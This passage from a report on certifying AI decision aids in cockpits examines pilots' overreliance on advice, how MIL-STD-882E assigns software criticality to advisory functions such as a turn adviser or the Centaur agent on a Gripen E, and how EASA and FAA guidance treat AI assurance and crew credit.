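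Workload also makes the problem worse. Airline pilots interviewed by Zhang and Reicherts's research group worried that a wrong recommendation would add to their work when they were busiest. They said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Both positions are reasonable, but together they leave nobody to catch errors in the recommendations pilots don't review. The evidence is mostly what pilots say, and a direct test would vary the workload while keeping the wrong advice the same.

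Time pressure changes how many options pilots consider. In the heart-attack scenario, many looked only at the first airport on the list. In the Hamburg closure scenario, which wasn't urgent, nearly all of them came up with their own options. Yet in that same scenario, six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic. Extra time lets a pilot check an aid's advice, but it doesn't make the pilot suspect that the advice leaves something out.

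Explanations have had mixed effects on overreliance. Designers hope that pilots will spot bad reasoning if the aid explains its advice. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but also studies in which they encouraged blind trust, even among experts. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* links more elaborate explanations to stronger overreliance. Showing the aid's confidence has worked better, provided that the confidence is accurate, but a model can be highly confident and wrong. Making people decide before seeing the advice also reduces overreliance, but users dislike it, and a pilot using the turn adviser would not have time to do it.

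*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a study suggesting that experience partly protects people against wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, and applying them to a cockpit would be even harder to justify.

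### Measurements an assessor could use

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists some of them, including the share of wrong advice that people follow and a two-part score that records both correct reliance on the AI and correct reliance on oneself. A second number is necessary because a pilot who rejects everything follows no wrong advice and also gets no benefit from the aid. For a hazard assessment, the useful measurements are probably these:

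| Measurement | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Share of wrong recommendations that pilots act on | Includes pilots who would have made the same choice unaided |
| Increase over baseline | The same share, minus the share of unaided pilots who make that choice | Needs a comparison group |
| Switching | Pilots choose, see the advice and choose again | Choosing first makes pilots think independently |
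| Problems missed | Share of unannounced events missed with the aid, compared with no aid | Needs events that unaided pilots normally notice |
| Correct advice rejected | Share of good recommendations that pilots refuse | Says nothing about wrong advice |
| Time to reject | Seconds from the wrong advice to the pilot's rejection of it | Useful only beside the time available |

The best measure of the aid's effect is how much more often pilots make the wrong choice with it than without it. This increase was about 63 percentage points for Hanover and 6 for Casablanca, with the same software and many of the same pilots. To judge severity, the assessor also needs the total share of wrong advice that pilots followed, because a turn into a hill is just as dangerous if the pilot would have chosen it without the aid. The time pilots take to reject wrong advice matters most for the turn adviser, because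 most experiments count a pilot who spots the wrong arrow after ten seconds as a success, even though the aircraft may already have hit the ground by then.

These rates can't be safely applied from one task to another. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The Hanover figure comes from pilots working alone with an hour to spare, using an aid that lacked one relevant fact and whose error would probably have sent them to a crowded airport. A crew whose aid advises a wrong turn in a valley differs in all these respects, and it is hard to say whether its rate would be higher or lower. An assessor who wants to use a rate should get it from representative pilots using the actual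 display at a realistic workload, with the kinds of error the aid is likely to make.

The number of trials limits what the assessor can claim. If all eight pilots in a trial reject a wrong turn, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 rejections in a row. Repeated trials with the same pilot provide weaker evidence, because a pilot who has seen wrong advice once is looking for it the next time. Refuting crew credit with a small trial is much easier than supporting it. If three of eight pilots follow the wrong turn, the true rate is probably at least 14 per cent, and the assessor can no longer assume that pilots will reliably catch the error.

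## How do military safety rules treat advice to a combat pilot?

The main American military safety standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, which covers ships, vehicles and munitions as well as aircraft. It takes the software's role into account from the start, so an aid that only advises can qualify for less rigorous development before anyone has studied how pilots use it. A civil assessor who wants crew credit, by contrast, has to argue for it one failure at a time, and experiments on reliance can undermine the argument.

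### Severity, control and rigour

Assessors start with the mishap, which the standard defines as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. They then place it in one of four severity categories.

| Severity | Results |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million |
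| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a smaller loss |

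Military safety rules classify a single death as catastrophic, whereas the civil definition usually requires at least two. The military rules also count financial loss, so losing a fighter worth tens of millions of dollars is catastrophic even if the pilot ejects unhurt.

For hardware, assessors combine severity with probability. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so for software they combine severity with the degree of control the software has. There are five software control categories:

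| Control category | What the software does | What can stop a fault from causing a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware | Nothing can reliably detect the fault and intervene |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, or displays information that requires the operator to take a predetermined action immediately | For control, independent safety mechanisms with time to intervene; for displays, the operator's action, if the information is right and on time |
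| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information that the operator uses to make decisions | The operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | Not applicable |

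A matrix then combines the control category with the severity to give a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

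The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how deeply the programme must analyse and test the software. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety work once the software has been judged not to affect safety.

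A programme that skips some of this work must record the gap as a risk, which is high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The standard requires the command that represents the users to concur formally before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but not a medium one. Assigning an aid index 3 instead of index 2 can therefore also remove the requirement for the pilots' representatives to agree to the risk.

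### The same crash at index 1 or index 3

Suppose the turn adviser from the earlier examples is fitted to a military aircraft, and a wrong arrow could send it into a hillside. The mishap is catastrophic whichever control category the assessor chooses. If the assessor decides that the arrow requires immediate action from the pilot, the software is semi-autonomous and gets index 1. If the assessor decides that it only informs the pilot's decision, the software is influential and gets index 3. At index 3, nobody has to examine the detailed design or the code for safety, so testers would have to catch a programming error that swaps left and right.

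The definitions do not make clear which choice is right, because they seem to have been written with warnings in mind. A "pull up" warning fits the semi-autonomous category well because the pilot has a rehearsed response, and the aircraft may hit the ground if the warning fails or comes late. The altitude aid that suggests a fuel-saving cruise level fits the influential category equally well.

The turn adviser does not fit neatly into either category. If the valley bends, the pilot must turn at once to survive. But if the valley is straight and the software wrongly displays "turn left", the pilot would crash only by following the advice. Because doing nothing is safe, the advice "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap", which is how the standard describes influential software. A test based on whether action is necessary works for omission errors, but it can put the most dangerous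 commission errors in the more lenient category.

Tactical advice may also fail to meet the requirement for a "predetermined" action. A "pull up" warning always calls for the same action, but a combat aid may recommend a different manoeuvre each time. An assessor could therefore argue that the aid isn't semi-autonomous, even though pilots have only seconds to follow its advice.

The redundant fault tolerant category looks like a better match because it includes safety-critical information used for critical decisions. It would give the turn adviser index 2. But the category requires several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and a pilot's judgement may not qualify as one. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) counts a human as an independent controller only if, among other things, the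 human receives data from a different source and decides independently. A pilot who checks the arrow against a terrain display that uses the same database fails the first condition.

This leaves no suitable category for an aid that gives safety-critical advice and has no independent backup when the pilot's response is not predetermined. Tran and colleagues propose a cautious rule that would resolve such cases. Every safety-significant function starts in the autonomous category and moves to a lower one only when its structure matches that category's description. They demonstrate their method on a car's brake-assist system, so applying it to tactical advice is an extrapolation.

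The standard is also inconsistent. It describes influential software as generating "safety-related" information, a term that its definitions section limits to marginal or negligible severity. Read strictly, this definition would exclude any software that could contribute to a death from the influential category, and the turn adviser would have to go into a higher one. But the matrix has an entry for influential software with catastrophic severity, which suggests that the drafters expected the combination. A more dangerous mistake would be to call the aid influential and then infer from the definition that its mishap must be marginal. The assessor would then arrive at index 4, and the assessment would not account for a crash.

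### How this differs from crew credit

In a civil assessment, the crew's expected response can lower the severity class. The American military method is stricter at this step. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the software safety authorities of the US armed services, bases the index on the unmitigated severity of a function's failure. If bad advice could send the aircraft into a hillside, the assessor can't lower the severity by assuming the pilot will ignore it. The guide also requires the assessor to consider what happens when each function is unavailable, malfunctions, acts out of sequence or acts at the wrong time, so a correct recommendation that arrives too late gets its own entry.

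The pilot's role affects the required level of rigour through the software's control category. A civil applicant who wants crew credit must show that the crew will recognise the problem and have time to correct it. The military definition of influential software has no such condition. It depends on what the software does and what the operator must do, so software that meets the definition qualifies for lower rigour without that evidence.

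However, the matrix limits how much an advisory role can lower the requirements. If the severity remains catastrophic and the software has some effect on safety, the index cannot fall below 3, which still requires analysis of the requirements and architecture and in-depth testing. In a civil assessment, full crew credit could lower the turn adviser from catastrophic to minor and its software from level A to level D. The civil method therefore requires better evidence about the pilot but can reduce the requirements much further.

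Other parts of MIL-STD-882E give less weight to human checks. Its list of ways to reduce risk puts design changes first and procedures and training last, and it advises against relying on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment alone when a mishap would be catastrophic or critical. An instruction to "verify all recommendations" is a procedure, so it ranks last. The standard also requires programmes to validate that the measures they select are effective. An optional appendix treats a human action much like a mechanical interlock when rating a software defect. If only one interlock or human action remains to prevent a catastrophic outcome, the risk is serious, and it takes three to make it low. If the pilot is the only check on an aid whose defect could be catastrophic, the risk would therefore be serious.

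These provisions apply to the risk of the hazard, while the index determines how much work goes into the software. An assessor can follow both sets of rules and still place an aid at index 3 when its only safeguard is a pilot who has two seconds to think.

### What official guidance adds

The Department of Defense's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), the longer companion to the standard, tells assessors to consider the credible worst case, whether the software generates safety-significant information, and how much authority it has. It also discourages programmes from limiting "safety-critical" to software whose failure alone would cause a mishap, and notes that joint review boards often reject such definitions. This advice helps counter the claim that a decision aid cannot be critical because a mishap would also require a mistake by the pilot.

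The handbook also warns that a change in how people use a system may require a new safety assessment, even if the software remains the same. MIL-STD-882E similarly calls for programme offices to track changes in users and missions after a system enters service. If a squadron comes to rely on an aid and stops cross-checking it, an assessor could cite both passages as grounds for reassessing the aid's category.

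Tran and colleagues searched the standard's supporting documents and two research databases and found little guidance on how to choose a category. They quote the handbook's instruction to assign a category to each safety-significant function and the 2018 guide's description of an accurate assessment as "imperative", but neither document explains how to make that assessment. They interpret the influential category more narrowly than the standard's text, limiting it to information that is not time-sensitive and does not call for immediate safety action. This would exclude most advice given during a fight, but it is the interpretation of three engineers, and programmes are not bound by it.

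Smith used fault trees to analyze the categories. These are diagrams of the failures that must coincide to produce a mishap. For autonomous software, the tree needs only one event, the software failure. For semi-autonomous software that displays information, Smith's software event is a failure to display safety-significant information. A tree for a decision aid would also need an event in which the display works but its advice is wrong.

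MIL-STD-882E has changed little since 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that Change 1 appeared on 27 September 2023 and mainly added provisions on harm to civilians. Hales lists no changes to the software tables. The working group had also considered replacing the standard with an industry one, but rejected the only serious candidate, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people. DeLuca (2024) reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a revision F if the department approved one. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a Department of the Air Force supplement dated 1 May, still cites revision E.

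Green, speaking in a personal capacity at a 2023 defence conference, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. The department has since worked to fill this gap. DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe an introductory AI course for safety engineers, which builds on Change 1 and on separate guidance about the level of rigour for machine learning. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a US Army aviation briefing, lists faster adoption of AI and the loss of institutional knowledge among the pressures on safety policy, and describes that policy as lacking detailed guidance. Better guidance on machine learning would help engineers carry out the work at a given index, but it would not necessarily help them decide whether an aid belongs at index 1 or index 3.

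### European and British military rules

European military rules leave more of the choice to national authorities. The European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs) follow the structure of EASA's civil rules and mostly govern who may design, approve and maintain military aircraft. The technical criteria are in a companion handbook, the European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC), adapted from an American military handbook. An authority selects from these criteria to suit each aircraft, so the treatment of an advisory function depends largely on the standards that the authority and the manufacturer agree to use.

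In the United Kingdom, Defence Standard 00-56 requires the contractor to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The Ministry of Defence's worksheet for functional safety analysis, described earlier, classifies failure conditions by their effects. If the safety case relies on the pilot to reject bad advice, the contractor has to say so openly and support the claim, much as a civil applicant would. The claim may still be weak, but a reviewer can find it and challenge it.

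### An AI agent in a Gripen E

An AI agent can both control an aircraft and advise its pilot, as flights in Sweden showed in 2025. Saab (2025) announced that it had completed three flights of a Gripen E fighter carrying Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. The aircraft handed control to Centaur, which flew complex manoeuvres in a simulated fight beyond visual range, where pilots can't see their opponents, and then cued the pilot to fire.

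The first flight took place on 28 May. In the third, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a pilot on board. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data and that the weapons were simulated. Airframer reports that the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

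| Task | Centaur's part | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring | Controlled the aircraft | Could take back control |
| Deciding when to fire | Gave a cue | Decided whether to act on it |
| Releasing a weapon | None | Simulated only |

Press accounts differ on Centaur's role. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says Centaur issued "fire commands". Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two flights were in a simulator and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If Shephard's account were right, Centaur would have been purely a decision aid. Saab's first-hand account, which most other reports follow, is more likely to be correct.

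The American standard does not bind a Swedish programme, but it is a useful comparison. Under it, the difference between a cue and a command would matter, even though the pilot sees a symbol and presses a button in both cases. A command that someone else must complete belongs in the redundant fault tolerant category, provided the required backups exist, while a cue that informs a decision could be classed as influential. For a catastrophic mishap, the command gets index 2 and the cue gets index 3.

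Manoeuvring is easier to classify. Software that flies the aircraft is autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether the pilot has time to intervene. Both categories give index 1 for a catastrophic mishap. Tran and colleagues would also assign software shared by several functions to the highest category that any of them needs. If the same part of Centaur chose the manoeuvres and the moment to fire, it would have to meet index 1 for both. If a later version left the flying to the pilot, the software that advises when to fire would no longer have to meet index 1 on these grounds, even if its advice were unchanged.

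### Why combat advice is harder to check

The Gripen E has one seat, so no second pilot can question the aid. A second pilot may not catch many more of the aid's errors, since adding a partner did not reduce automation errors in Skitka's experiment. But a single pilot must also fly, talk on the radio and watch for threats, which leaves less time to check the aid.

Combat pilots sometimes have little time to assess advice, and delay always carries a risk. Two fighters 60 kilometres apart, each flying towards the other at 300 metres a second, would meet in 100 seconds. A pilot may have time to question an early recommendation to turn, but a cue to fire may be useful for only a few seconds. A civil crew in doubt can often delay or break off, but a combat pilot who hesitates may give the opponent the first shot, so rejecting the advice is not automatically the safe option.

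Some judgements also have no second source. A pilot can compare an altimeter with a standby instrument, but can't identify a radar contact by eye when it is beyond visual range. Other aircraft or a ground controller may be able to help, unless they are out of contact or rely on the same track. If the aid has already combined all the available sensor data into the label "hostile", the pilot has little left to compare it with. Centaur's arrangement may make the label even harder to check, because a pilot who has not been flying the manoeuvres may have a weaker grasp of how the fight developed.

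Bad advice can also endanger people outside the pilot's aircraft. A wrong cue to fire could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft or the passengers of an airliner and leave the pilot who followed it unharmed. Civil severity definitions focus on the aircraft and its occupants, but MIL-STD-882E can cover such deaths because its definition of a mishap does not depend on where the victims are.

### A mishap or a lost engagement

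Not every bad outcome in combat is a mishap. The definition covers *unintentional* death and damage, and the standard's foreword speaks of protecting people from *accidental* death. When an opponent shoots down an aircraft, the opponent intended it. Applied to an aid that recommends manoeuvres and firing times, the definition gives roughly these results:

| What happens after wrong advice | Is it a mishap? |
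|---|---|
| The pilot turns into the ground or another friendly aircraft | Yes |
| The pilot fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake | Probably, because the pilot meant to fire but not to kill those people |
| The pilot turns the wrong way and an enemy missile hits the aircraft | Probably not, because the enemy caused the loss deliberately |
| The pilot misses the chance to fire and the opponent escapes | No |

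There are good reasons to keep lost engagements out of a safety assessment. Every tactic carries some risk of defeat. If each weakness in a combat aid counted as a catastrophic hazard, even software that only informs the pilot's tactics would need the analysis and in-depth testing of index 3. Military services have other ways to find out whether equipment helps win fights, such as operational testing, and they can require rigorous software development by contract for the sake of the mission.

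The separation works badly for a decision aid when one software error can cause outcomes in several rows of the table. Suppose the aid confuses the positions of two aircraft. Depending on where they are, the pilot may collide with a friend, fire at one or turn into an enemy's missile. If the assessor finds the first two outcomes credible, the software receives the rigour required for a catastrophic mishap, which also protects the pilot from the missile. If the assessor rules them out and treats the aid as purely tactical, the safety rules may require no work on it, even though its errors could still kill the pilot.

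Change 1 gives more weight to civilian harm. It defines the term and adds civilian protection to the requirements that programmes should identify. The examples that prompted the change were features of weapons, such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. A decision aid could do the most harm to civilians where targets are misidentified, but Hales's summary of the Pentagon's action plan puts misidentification under a separate objective from the one that led to Change 1.

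## What do the new aviation rules for AI say about reliance?

The American military standard combines severity with the software's degree of control, so an advisory role directly reduces the work required on the software. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, treats severity and control separately. The AI level describes how the system and the person share authority. The safety assessment determines criticality, which sets the development assurance level in the usual way.

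### Authority and harm on separate scales

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. Its AI levels run from assistance to full automation:

| AI level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts automatically, as the person directs | Full |
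| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically, and the person can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts automatically, with nobody supervising | Not applicable |

A decision aid that recommends an action is at Level 1B, even if it offers only two options. EASA's simplest example is an aid that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes. The turn adviser is at the same level, because the pilot decides whether to turn. (The "B" in "1B" has nothing to do with development assurance level B.)

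The AI level stays fixed in service and reflects the most that the system can do. An applicant who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one. None of this depends on how much harm the system could cause, so every combination of authority and harm is possible:

| | Little harm if wrong | Great harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1B | Suggests a cruising altitude | Suggests a turn in a valley in cloud |
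| Level 2A | Adjusts the cabin lighting | Decides whether to continue a landing or go around |

A Level 1 system can still be hazardous. If a developer replaced the logic of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system, with a learned model, the system would be at Level 1B because the pilot flies every manoeuvre. Its wrong advice would still be hazardous, as it is today. An assessor who took "Level 1" to mean "low risk" would wrongly treat the altitude aid and the turn adviser alike.

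The AI level has no effect on the severity of a failure condition. A pilot has "full authority" at Level 1B to reject bad advice, but that authority doesn't help them spot it. The mistake is easy to make because a low AI level does reduce some of the work. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives apply, and some human factors objectives apply only from Level 2 upwards.

Developers also describe their products in terms of who has authority over decisions. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports on FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company says. That is a good reason to put the system at Level 1, but an assessor would still have to ask what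 happens if it compares two airports wrongly and the crew accepts the result.

### No AI at level A or B for now

In Issue 02, EASA also restricts how critical an AI component may be. The restriction applies to the item development assurance level (IDAL) and depends on how the model learns:

- **Supervised learning**, in which a model trains on labelled examples: EASA will initially accept no items at IDAL A or B.
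- **Unsupervised learning**, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data: EASA will initially accept only items at IDAL D.

These limits cover everything in what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software. It includes at least one learned model and the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

EASA's reasons are that it has little operational experience with its new guidance and that nobody has yet settled how applicants can meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. One difficult objective is to quantify how much worse a model may perform on data it has never seen.

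Some established checks are also meaningless for neural networks. Software testers measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a neural network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

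EASA adds that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent, as they normally can when two items are independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, take this to mean that the AI element must meet the full rigour of its assigned level even when it is a small part of a larger system. EASA's wording leaves some doubt about whether conventional protection outside the constituent could lower the level of the whole constituent.

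Issue 02 is guidance, not law, but EASA can apply it to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how the project will deal with a new issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has done this for several early applications.

### What the later proposals keep and change

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal classifies AI systems by their authority, and that safety impact is "an additional criterion" for adjusting assurance, as it is for conventional systems, so the two scales remain separate. EASA also says that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and rules out safety-related systems that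 keep learning in service.

The limit on criticality may be looser than before. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels AL2 to AL6. Issue 02 listed numbered levels beside the lettered ones, and for supervised learning it excluded AL1, AL2 and AL3. If the numbers mean the same in both documents, the proposal would admit AL2 and AL3, and a hazardous failure condition would no longer exclude an AI component. The article does not explain how the two sets of numbers relate, so this reading is only probable.

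120magl also lists "hybrid AI with high safety impact" among the exclusions. Hybrid AI combines several techniques, and EASA classes large language models as hybrid AI. A cockpit adviser based on a language model may therefore face a lower limit than a neural network trained for a single task.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 essay on the opening chapters, describes two other changes. EASA adds a Level 0 for background systems that have no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision, while decision aids stay at Level 1B. It would also allow a lower assurance level for some systems that make flying safer overall.

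These documents had the following status at the latest dates for which there are reports:

| Document | Status | Limit on criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | No items at IDAL A or B; only IDAL D for unsupervised learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not published its responses by 10 September | Reportedly excludes potentially catastrophic systems |
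| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Reportedly allows a one-level reduction for some systems |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026, but still to come on 10 September | Will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation |

The second proposal matters most for cockpit aids because it will connect the general framework to existing aircraft certification rules. Until it does, applicants have to work out for themselves how a hazard class from the functional hazard assessment fits the new AI requirements. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the first proposal also aims to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, so applicants with aids in those areas can expect the regulator to be more receptive.

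EASA has also moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the guidance on human factors, according to Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. This is sensible, since human factors specialists know how to test whether pilots check what they are told. But in Issue 02, applicants must always carry out the ethics assessment in full, while the depth of the human factors work can vary with the AI level and criticality. If an assessor classifies an aid as minor on the assumption that pilots will catch its mistakes, the low classification could reduce the work that would have tested that assumption.

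Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Awareness helps, but Skitka's experiment suggests that it does not help enough to justify crew credit.

### A reason to argue for a lower class

Misleading advice that is hazardous normally requires level B, and Issue 02 excludes AI items at level B. An applicant whose aid falls into this class has four options:

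- Argue that the failure is only major, which allows level C.
- Change the architecture so that the AI item no longer needs level B.
- Replace the learned model with conventional software.
- Wait until EASA relaxes the limit.

The first option takes by far the least work, because it changes only the worksheet, not the product. Crew credit is also the obvious argument, since the pilot has full authority at Level 1B. The limit therefore gives applicants a reason to claim that pilots will notice bad advice. This is an inference from how the rules fit together, not an observed pattern.

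Applicants always had some reason to prefer a lower hazard class, but it used to matter less. Moving from level C to level B normally adds a few software objectives and more independent checking. Under Issue 02, EASA will consider an application for an AI item at level C but not at level B. Applicants using unsupervised learning have even more reason to prefer a lower class, because a major classification would normally lead to level C, which is too high for EASA to consider.

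Honest engineers can disagree about the class because small trials leave so much uncertainty about pilots' behaviour, and a company will find the argument for "major" more persuasive if "hazardous" would end the project. EASA must still agree to the classification, and it could scrutinise AI aids classified just below the limit most closely. If such an aid would be hazardous or catastrophic without crew credit, the applicant should have to produce good evidence about how pilots behave.

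The limit also gives applicants who can't get a learned model approved at level B a strong reason to choose the second option and surround the model with conventional checks. That could make the aid safer. Their choice probably depends on how readily EASA accepts crew credit. If EASA accepts it on the basis of an unsupported claim about pilots, few companies will pay for an independent monitor.

EASA says it will revisit the restrictions as it gains experience with AI. It will learn from the first approved systems whether its new assurance methods work. It will learn less about reliance on dangerous advice, because bad advice from an aid approved at level C or D should do limited harm. An airline might record 100,000 hours with an altitude aid and still not know how its pilots would respond if an aid advised a wrong turn near a mountain.

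### Effort in proportion to reliance

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) has since written that assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". This principle would help assessors resist weak claims of crew credit. Two aids with the same authority could need very different amounts of assurance work if pilots rely on one more than the other.

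The paper gives a specific test, but only for AI tools that approved organisations use, such as manufacturers and maintenance companies. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it works properly. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without this verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, an AI tool might search photographs of a wing for cracks. A crack it misses does little harm if an inspector also examines the whole wing, but if the inspector looks only where the tool has marked a crack, nobody will find the ones it missed.

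EASA does not apply this test to cockpit aids, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. The turn adviser would fail, and the altitude aid would pass because the crew has independent checks and time to use them. One weakness of the comparison is that an organisation can keep a signed record of every inspection, whereas a pilot's check may be a glance that nobody can confirm afterwards.

The principle also leaves open where reliance should enter the assessment. If the assessor classified wrong advice by assuming that the pilot follows it, the severity already includes reliance, and adding more work because of reliance would count it twice. If the assessor gave crew credit, a separate measure of reliance could expose the mistake. It would be simpler to account for reliance when assigning the severity class, because every later step depends on that class.

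EASA also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Several are directly useful for a decision aid:

- What decision or action may the system influence?
- What should people not use it for?
- Is the expected human role realistic in both normal and abnormal operations?
- How will the organisation detect misuse and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service?

The third question is central to crew credit. EASA adds that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. When it discusses monitoring in service, it mentions declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse, but not a gradual rise in pilots' reliance. Monitoring for those problems might not detect a crew that stops checking a reliable aid.

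The paper has no legal force. EASA presents it as a contribution to international discussion and says that other authorities need not copy its model unchanged.

### The American approach

The FAA has begun with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the seven principles in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, three of which bear on decision aids. The FAA wants to keep existing safety methods unless they are clearly inadequate, to start with less critical uses, and to avoid treating AI like a person. Designers and developers remain accountable for what their systems do.

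Under the first principle, the FAA's existing guidance on crew credit should apply to AI aids too. The roadmap's gradual approach has much the same short-term effect as EASA's limit, but it has no fixed cut-off at level B, so applicants are probably under less pressure to stay below a particular class. But applicants also know less in advance about what the FAA will accept.

One of the FAA's first AI projects involved a real counterpart to the altitude aid from earlier sections. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and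 the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, its document for resolving new certification questions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Recommended Cruise Level was classified at level D "since it only provides recommendations with the pilot always in the loop". The level seems right, but a stronger reason for it is that a bad altitude suggestion does little harm before someone corrects it. The turn adviser also only makes recommendations to a pilot who is always in the loop, yet its bad advice can be catastrophic. If later applicants cite Recommended Cruise Level as a precedent for advisory AI in general, they will be using the wrong reason.

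The project was also unusually easy to test because the network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can compare the outputs of the two and count how often they differ. A tactical aid trained on simulated fights may have no existing algorithm to compare it with.

### The missing industry standard

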